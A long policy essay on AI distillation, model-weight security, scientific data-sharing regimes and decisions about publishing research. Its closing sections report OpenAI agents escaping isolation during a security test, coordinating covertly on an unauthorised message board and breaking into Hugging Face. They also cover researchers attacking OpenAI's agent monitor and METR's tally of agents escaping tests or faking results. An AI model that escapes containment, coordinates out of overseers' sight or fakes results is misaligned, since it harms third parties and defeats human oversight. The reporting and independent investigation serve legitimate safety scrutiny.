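According to CEPA, the companies behind the July 2026 open letter on open weights asked policymakers not to confuse distillation, which every major lab uses, with unlawful misappropriation. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with misappropriation. In practice, the difference depends on whether a company has permission and whether it uses deceit. Nvidia openly trains on Qwen's answers, while the companies Anthropic described used, by its account, false identities and stolen payment cards.

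American law is poorly suited to the second kind. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) points out that prosecutors can rarely reach suspects in China under the computer-fraud statute, and that a company suing over trade secrets would have to prove that specific answers from its model gave a rival specific abilities. Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale in June, according to Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026).

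The main proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would use export controls and sanctions against foreign offenders. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed it. It was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it.

The administration has mostly relied on warnings. Kratsios issued a memo on industrial-scale distillation in April (ASIS International), and the agencies' September advisory recommends that companies share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, but the administration held off to avoid friction with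 Beijing. By October, it had still not listed any open-weight developer over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). China has threatened countermeasures if the administration does more.

### Theft of weights

Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model at once. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which listed 38 ways to attack a lab and defined five levels of security by the attacker each should stop:

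1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' top-priority operations

RAND thought the fifth level was out of reach at the time and would need help from national security agencies.

Labs' own security ratings give limited assurance against theft by states. When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers and insiders. By its own account, this puts it at about RAND's third security level. One measure limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, it would take more than 18 days to copy out 1.6 terabytes, the approximate file size for a model as large as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Such a limit does not protect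 training methods, because a training recipe fits in a short document.

The confirmed cases vary widely. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sending it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a security test and broke into parts of the company's research systems and Hugging Face's, as Hansen recounts.

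None of these cases involved an outsider breaking in and taking the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak reassurance, because a company may not notice a careful theft and has reasons to keep quiet if it does.

### The rediscovery of reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and that its performance improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the data and the model's full reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the reasoning.

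DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview, it published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

The core of the recipe is short. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, and a program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answers score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the words of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. DeepSeek used little more than this to raise its base model's score on AIME from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

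Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reported the same kind of learning in a small model that played a number game, using under $30 of computing. In March the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a full training recipe with code and data. Applied to the Qwen model that DeepSeek had used in its own trial-and-error experiment, DAPO scored 50 per cent on AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47, in half the training steps. The DAPO team's first attempt with DeepSeek's published algorithm had reached only 30 per cent, so even DeepSeek's open paper had left out know-how that took a strong team about eight weeks to work out.

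DeepSeek developed the scoring method itself and published it in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The dispute is about training data. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its service into revealing hidden reasoning. In the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that its base model's training data included many web pages written with OpenAI models. Mahmood, in testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack. The agencies' list of twelve teacher models does not include o1.

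R1 may have benefited from OpenAI's models, but its method does not seem to have needed o1's hidden reasoning. The replications support this, though many started from Qwen models, whose training data may contain answers from other companies' models.

Reasoning was also easy to rediscover because many groups were already working on it, a program can check a maths answer, and the effect shows up in small models. A method that only works in an enormous training run, or that depends on costly private data, would probably stay secret for longer.

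### How much time withholding buys

OpenAI's secrecy about o1 gave it a lead of about four months over any comparable model that people could download. The announcement revealed the most useful fact, that the approach worked, and a company can hardly sell a product without revealing that much.

Safeguards against distillation can also delay competitors. In October Anthropic reported that its new measures had left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data to harvest, according to EconoTimes. This is an early figure from the company about its own product. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) offers a little outside support, citing an unnamed source who says that such safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5. If the source is right, the delay suggests that distillation contributed more than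 a little to Z.ai's work. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November.

The safeguards also affect honest developers. Those who edit earlier parts of a conversation, often for good reasons, now get errors unless they change their software, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains. One company's safeguards also don't stop distillers from switching to a less careful supplier. Anthropic says that Z.ai gave up on extracting Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Distillers can also buy other people's saved conversations from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as much harder to stop.

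Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting who may use a model therefore seems to protect it better than filtering everyone's requests, though it shuts out most legitimate users.

Withholding may also limit the scale at which rivals can work. Pan's $30 experiment showed that the method works, but it did not produce a rival to o1, and a company that knows the method still needs chips to use it at full scale. Interconnects describes distillation as a way for companies short of chips to benefit from other companies' chips. Blocking distillation should therefore hurt them most when they also cannot rent computing power abroad, which a US rule of November 2026 also restricts. They would still have the answers they had already collected.

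## Data-sharing agreements and restrictions: the case record

Scientists shared data across borders long before companies trained large models on it. Their record includes some of the best evidence for openness and lengthy disputes about who controls shared data and who profits from it.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort by laboratories in six countries, produced the first reference sequence of human DNA between 1990 and 2003. The geneticist David Haussler recalls in UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that before the project began, successful investigators kept their data to themselves for as long as they could. In February 1996 about 50 of the project's scientists and funders met in Bermuda and agreed on the Bermuda Principles, under which large centres would automatically publish every assembled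 stretch of human DNA longer than 1,000 letters, preferably every day, and send finished sequences to public databases at once.

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the American National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing. Both made rapid data release a condition of their grants.

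Laboratories had practical reasons to release data daily. It kept them from sequencing the same stretch twice and showed which centres were falling behind. It also made raw sequences public before anyone could patent them. But some governments allowed this only under pressure. Germany's research ministry let laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months and then gave a group of German drug companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 two leaders of the American project wrote to the ministry that a country with such a policy was not participating in the Human Genome Project. A leading German sequencer threatened to refuse a grant of about $12 million unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories, and it later could not trace any patents to the privileged access. Japan received a similar letter. Its science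 agency never changed its written policy but let its scientists follow the Bermuda rules.

The rules put some countries at a greater disadvantage than others. American inventors could apply for a patent up to a year after publishing a sequence, while many other patent systems allowed no such delay. In 1997 some centres were still falling short of the principles, releasing data only every three months. The geneticist Maynard Olson objected that scientists needed more than a day to find out whether a machine had been working properly.

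### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The Protein Data Bank, an archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, took much longer to make sharing compulsory. Deposits were voluntary when it opened in 1971. In the 1980s scientists worried about losing valuable data, and some petitioned for a rule requiring anyone who published a structure to deposit it. Crystallographers issued guidelines in 1989, and in time most journals adopted the rule, so scientists who wanted credit for a structure had to share it.

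Public agencies and charities in America, Europe and Asia pay for the archive. Berman and Burley, in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, give figures for the American centre that add up to about $7.5 million for 2023. They estimate that replacing all the structures would cost about $21 billion, or roughly $100,000 each, while processing a new one costs $420.

Google DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. The archive's European branch argues in *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* that AlphaFold 2 would have been impossible without the archive's structures. The branch stands to benefit from this claim, but it is hard to dispute because the other large collections belonged to drug companies that kept them private. DeepMind also worked with a European public institute to publish more than 200 million predictions. The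 institute's parent organisation, EMBL, says this probably increased the total amount of research.

DeepMind built AlphaFold 3 using public data on protein structures, but when it announced the model in 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website, with a daily limit. The company later released the weights for non-commercial use, at its "sole discretion". Because the structures were public, others could build their own versions, and several did within months. One academic project, OpenFold, has used about $17 million of donated computing, or about $460,000 for each of 37 contributors, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Drug companies support the project because they do not want to depend on Google. Public data therefore limited how long DeepMind could keep the ability to itself, but only groups that could find the computing power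 were able to build their own versions.

Bermuda and the Protein Data Bank are famous partly because they worked, which makes them a biased sample. Maxson Jones and colleagues also describe less successful schemes from the same period. A French centre expected researchers to make their data public within a year but could not enforce it. A British centre required users to share their results but set no deadline, and it suspended access to some of its own data during a patent dispute. The schemes that lasted had funders or journals that could withhold something scientists needed. This plausibly explains why they lasted, but the evidence is only a handful of cases. Case histories can show that an arrangement is possible and how people made it work, but they are a poor guide to how often similar arrangements fail, because few people write about databases that went unused.

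### Virus sequences and the GISAID disputes

GISAID, a database launched in 2008, shares virus sequences on the condition that users identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and do not pass it on. The laboratories keep their rights in the data. These terms attracted contributors who would not have given their data to a fully open database. By March 2021 GISAID had more than 700,000 coronavirus genomes from over 160 countries, as Wadman (2021) reported in *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*.

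The same conditions give GISAID power over everyone who builds on the data. In 2023 the journal *Science* reported that researchers had lost access, possibly in retaliation for criticism. GISAID denied retaliating and promised to improve its governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global virus database pledges clarity*.

A larger dispute began on 1 October 2025, when GISAID stopped updating a data file for Nextstrain, a free website that tracks how viruses evolve. Nextstrain had relied on the file since February 2020. GISAID said its resources were limited and offered to run Nextstrain's analysis itself. Bedford and Neher (2025) explain in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that they declined because they continually revise their methods and want to keep their analyses separate from other people's.

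In January 2026 GISAID published its reasons for ending four such feeds, in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026*. It said all four users kept ordinary access. It accused one of giving personal login details to other people, and another of running a website from which anyone could anonymously download details of more than 17 million viruses. If true, both practices broke promises GISAID had made to its contributors. But in the case that matches Nextstrain's, GISAID said it ended the feed because hardly anyone was downloading the data packages Nextstrain prepared from it. In *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026), Nextstrain and the other projects accused GISAID of rewriting history. GISAID's statement gives the conclusions of its audits without the evidence, so outsiders cannot use it to judge the more serious accusations.

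The main alternative to GISAID is a group of public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan. These databases allow anonymous downloads and have almost no governance, according to Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025). The article proposes that the World Health Organization (WHO) run a database with open but traceable access. Nextstrain still uses the public databases, but their coverage is patchy because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Dropping all conditions could therefore leave scientists with less data to share.

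### Extraction and benefit sharing

Some countries distrust unconditional sharing because of what happened when they tried it. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO after an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Its government objected that poor countries supplied viruses for free and then could not afford the vaccines. Indonesia later became one of the first countries to share through GISAID. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron coronavirus variant, and dozens of governments responded by banning travellers from southern Africa.

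Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of labelled speech from its community and built its own speech recognition system. It has refused to give the recordings to large technology companies because it fears they would sell the language back to its speakers. Its licence lets others use the data only in ways that benefit Māori.

The usual reply to this objection is benefit sharing, in which those who profit from data give something back to those who supplied it. In 2025 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention launched the Cali Fund. They ask large companies that profit from genetic sequence data to contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. Payment is voluntary, which is a serious weakness because companies can already download the data.

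The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted on 20 May 2025, would go further. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and medicines they produced in a pandemic, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices. States left the details to an annex, which they must finish before any of them can sign the agreement.

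Countries negotiating the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement missed their first deadline and, on 22 May 2026, extended the talks by a year. In July the African countries and the European Union put forward rival designs, which Buder (2026) compares in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on where data should be held, on what terms laboratories may share it and when the duty to share benefits begins. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms that the WHO would then negotiate with each manufacturer.

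Cullinan's *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026) reports that nearly every regional group was calling for contracts by September. The EU's negotiator had warned that ideological polarisation might derail the agreement. The September round ended without consensus, though delegates told Ramakrishnan that positions were moving closer (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November the member states again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

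Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that access to data gives poorer countries much bargaining power. A company that refuses the terms can often get the same virus or sequence elsewhere, and proving which sequence it used may be impractical. Tying benefits to data also slows the scientific collaboration that vaccines depend on. Love proposes that governments instead impose benefit-sharing obligations when they authorise or buy a product, whatever data went into it.

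This criticism applies even more to AI training data, because a developer may mix one community's recordings or texts with trillions of words from elsewhere. A government can control whether a product goes on sale far more easily than it can trace which data the product was trained on. But Love's remedy favours large markets, because a manufacturer might leave a small, poor country rather than accept its terms. The remedy therefore works for such countries only if richer ones impose the same obligations.

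### Restrictions on sending data abroad

The United States and China both restrict data exports mainly for security reasons. A US Justice Department rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and covers transfers to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to people and companies under their control. It applies to "bulk" data, such as the genomes of more than 100 Americans or the health records of more than 10,000. The rule bans Americans from selling such data to the listed countries and bans most deals that would give those countries access to bulk genomes. It allows some employment, supply and investment deals if the company meets security requirements. The rule covers data even if it is encrypted or the names have been removed. One of the government's stated worries was that rival states would use the data to develop AI.

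The rule exempts work under federal grants, which fund much of American medical research. The NIH closed part of that gap on 4 April 2025, when it barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access repositories of genetic and health data. It also forbids approved users to publish generative AI models, including their weights, that they train on its controlled genetic data, because a model can memorise parts of its training data.

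China had restricted its own data earlier. Under rules from March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it sends abroad sensitive personal information on more than 10,000 people, ordinary personal information on more than a million, or anything the state classes as "important data". Smaller transfers need a standard contract or a certificate, and some are exempt. Genetic data has stricter rules. Foreign organisations may not collect it in China, and sending out gene sequences from more than 500 people can require a security review. Draft rules from 2026 would also ban the export of models trained on key sensitive data.

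American counterintelligence officials complained in 2021 that China collected American health data while refusing access to its own. The NIH ban made access more equal by reducing it on both sides. Researchers who study rare diseases probably lose the most, because they may need patients from many countries to find enough cases. The security gain is hard to measure, since people usually never learn that their genome is in a foreign database.

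### Grading biological data by risk

Some biological data could help a model design a more dangerous virus, so several developers have left it out of training. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the model did badly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. The protein model ESM3 also got worse at virus tasks after its developers left out viral proteins.

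But anyone can put public data back. Some of the researchers behind *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting such sequences and at recognising coronavirus variants that escape immunity. They conclude that controls should apply to the data itself, before developers get it, and they propose five levels:

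| Level | Examples of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Measurements of which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Checks on users' identity |
| 3 | Measurements of how human viruses spread, cause disease or escape immunity | Approval of each use |
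| 4 | Measurements of virus variants more dangerous than natural ones | Screening of users in advance |

The levels would apply only to new data. The researchers add that controlling this data would make open-weight models safer to release. More than 100 researchers had called for similar controls after a 2025 conference, though not for these five levels specifically. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) emphasises that most data would stay open.

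The proposal assumes that a model learns more about danger from measurements of what a virus does than from its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will grow. If such models keep improving, most of the risk would come from data that is already public, and the levels would need redrawing.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines another difficulty, which is speed. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any virus causing a significant outbreak. But scientists published the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on about 11 January 2020, and the WHO didn't declare an emergency until 30 January. If the exception had depended on that declaration, it would have come almost three weeks late. A new genome would need only level 1 access, which could be quick, but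 under existing controls NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and researchers can rarely appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want fixed deadlines and an independent appeal body. They also accept that the levels will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

### Agreements to widen access

At Davos in January 2019, Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "data free flow with trust", meaning that data should cross borders freely among countries that protect privacy and security. G20 leaders endorsed the phrase in Osaka that June. India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to join the separate Osaka declaration on digital trade. Indian officials argued that data was a form of national wealth and that developing countries needed time to write their own rules. Governments can agree to the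 phrase in principle while each decides what counts as trust. The proposal has since led to a programme of work at the OECD, but it does not oblige any country to share a particular dataset.

The European Health Data Space, created by a 2025 EU regulation, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for research and for purposes such as training AI. Applicants will need a permit from a national body and will work in a secure online environment, from which they can take only anonymous results. Patients can opt out. The research provisions start to apply in March 2029 for most data and in 2031 for genetic data. Countries outside the EU can apply to join from 2034 if they offer comparable access in return. The plan is ambitious but has no results yet, and for its first several years it will mainly widen access within Europe.

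Public training corpora, text collections that anyone may download, need no permits because they use material that is free to share. In June 2025 the non-profit EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under open licences. They used it to train 7-billion-parameter models that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of that size, which showed that a developer could match the open models of 2023 without unlicensed text. Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, covers more languages and contains about 2 trillion tokens, a tenth of the number Nvidia used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. Languages with few digitised books gain little from either collection.

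### Computing on data without copying it

A trusted research environment lets people use sensitive data without taking it away. Approved researchers send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY does this with patients' records. UK Biobank holds health and genetic data from half a million volunteers. In 2024 it began moving from sending out copies to requiring most researchers to work on its own platform, where they pay for computing time.

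AI makes these environments more expensive, because training a large model takes far more computing than an ordinary statistical study. Bloomfield and colleagues say that small laboratories could not comply with their proposal unless someone funded a shared platform. The proposal would also bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, so other scientists could use such a model only inside the environment or through a hosted service.

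Federated learning leaves each dataset where it is. Every participant starts with the same model, trains it on local data, and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. A central computer averages the changes, giving more weight to larger datasets, and sends out the updated model for another round. Suppose one hospital has 1,000 patients and another has 3,000, and training changes one of these numbers by 0.2 at the first and 0.6 at the second. The combined change is (1,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.6) / 4,000 = 0.5.

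In 2021, twenty institutions on several continents used federated learning to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. The shared model scored 16 per cent higher on average, on a standard measure of accuracy, than models trained at single sites. Ten drug companies also used federated learning to train joint models on their confidential chemical data between 2019 and 2022, in a European project with a budget of €18.4 million. Apheris, a company in the OpenFold project, is building a federated version of OpenFold's model from private protein structures, but only the companies that contribute data will be able to use it.

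Besides computing power, federated learning requires participants to store their data in compatible formats, run compatible software and agree on who supervises the work. The model updates they send can also reveal some of the underlying data, and researchers have reconstructed training images from them. Adding random noise to the updates reduces this risk but usually makes the model less accurate. Some laws also restrict who may receive the results of a computation, as the NIH does with generative models, so keeping the data in its home country does not by itself make a cross-border project legal.

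## Publishing or withholding research: the case record

A hospital can let outsiders compute on its records without handing them over. Research is harder to share in part, because anyone who reads a paper knows what is in it, so governments and laboratories have to decide before publication whether to withhold it. American officials wrote a rule for this during the Cold War and had to apply it to research on a bird flu virus in 2011, well before AI companies faced the same choice.

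### Classify research or leave it alone

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from open university research. A National Academy of Sciences study concluded in 1982 that a lot of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication had contributed little. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, cites this finding. Under the policy, the results of fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires secrecy, the agency paying for the research has to classify it, and should decide this before awarding the grant.

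The advantage is that scientists know before they start whether their work will be restricted. The weakness is an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which lets Congress control unclassified research by law. COGR, an association of research universities, gives the example of Congress moving satellites, including research satellites and related data, out of the Commerce Department's export rules. An article from the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, had already warned of a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memo. The rule has lasted anyway, and the Defense Department later reaffirmed it, according to AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

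NSDD-189 matters less for AI than for most sciences. It covers federally funded work at universities and laboratories, but not proprietary research or industrial development. A professor with a federal grant can publish a new way to train models, but the directive does not require OpenAI or Google to disclose what they have learned.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams with American government funding, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

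That December, an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals print the general findings but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. The board could not require this because the research was unclassified. *Science* said its decision would depend on whether the government set up a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

Nobody managed to set one up in time, which was partly why a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured printing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting for publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clearer that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board also thought that the papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm, and that knowing the mutations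 could help scientists watch for dangerous strains in nature. The journals printed both papers in full in May and June, after the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence.

The dispute delayed publication by about half a year. No one is known to have misused the papers since, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because few people had the skill to try. A clearer lesson is that a plan to publish only part of a finding needs a working system for sharing the rest, and that this system is best set up before a finished paper is in dispute.

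### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2, the text generator that prompted Shevlane and Dafoe's paper, in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

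By then the secrecy had already failed, because two graduate students had published their own copy of the full-size model in August, using about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its outside partners had found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the next-largest model. Other partners found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

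OpenAI's fears look exaggerated for this model. But releasing it in steps was a low-risk way to find that out, because OpenAI could have stopped if a smaller version had caused trouble. OpenAI also told the public what it feared and, later, what it had found.

OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4. The GPT-4 Technical Report, published in March 2023, runs to about 100 pages, many of them on risks, but omits the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. It said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against openness, but set no date for telling the public. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to be so open in its early years. Competition alone would explain every omission, so outsiders cannot tell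 how much safety influenced the decision.

### What developers disclose now

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. They asked each company to report on its own practices, compiled reports for the six that did not submit one, and let companies respond before finalizing the scores.

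| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. That drop overstates the decline in disclosure, because Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the questions and added companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but had since stopped. Companies that filled in their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect willingness to complete a report.

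Scores on the index vary widely among developers that publish weights. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models far more people use, averaged 30. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined what developers disclose about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by applying 24 of the index's requirements to 41 releases of models that anyone can obtain. Open-source models met 16 of the 24 on average, and open-weight models met five.

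Developers also tend to disclose less in later releases. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3. Meta named the sources of Llama 1's training data and the share that came from each, but gave no equivalent list for later models. Islam and Zaman counted an earlier disclosure only if the new documents said it still applied, so some of these drops may come from careless paperwork. Even so, none of the 41 releases met the requirement to report how much the training data overlapped with the tests used to grade the model.

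Chinese companies have shared their engineering more freely. In October 2026 Xiaomi published a detailed technical report on its MiMo-V2.6 model, along with some of the training environments, which are automatically scored simulated tasks on which a model practises. It also let the public follow the training on a live dashboard. MiMo-V2.6 was then the top open model on a leading index, and Brand and Lambert call the release of environments rare for a model of this size. They also cite estimates that DeepSeek made a gross margin of up to 90 per cent with its serving software before giving the software away that month.

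DeepSeek has become more open about how it runs its models but less so about its training data. This is plausibly because a full account of the data would help anyone trying to sue over copyright or prove distillation, whereas releasing serving software would not.

Closed American companies mostly publish test results. Wan and colleagues found that these evaluations were broad but seldom gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) notes that companies cite security and privacy as reasons for withholding information.

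### Safety findings

When a company keeps a training method secret, its rivals have to spend money rediscovering it, but when it hides a safety failure, they may repeat the accident and harm people who never agreed to the risk.

The largest test of disclosure so far followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, according to their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning.

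The terms of METR's investigation were fairly good. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* explains that METR took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR told readers that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to the conclusions. The main limitation was that the investigation did not cover earlier episodes during training or OpenAI's own repairs.

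Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate. His letter cites researchers who suggested that OpenAI knew by June that a German website had been hijacked. If they are right, OpenAI had a warning that Hugging Face lacked before the July attack.

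Attackers could learn from a full log, which is a good reason to withhold some details for a while. The software industry's practice of fixing flaws before publishing them has begun to work for AI too. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. In October, about ten weeks after the test ended, METR published the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR had not checked the patches.

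One company's failures are probably relevant to other companies too. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

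### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR.

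OpenAI said an investigation found a pattern of violations of its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and it did not connect them to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not said publicly what information was involved.

The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), their joint letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also deny leaking concerns about a new model to the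 press, and they fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to give outside auditors less access.

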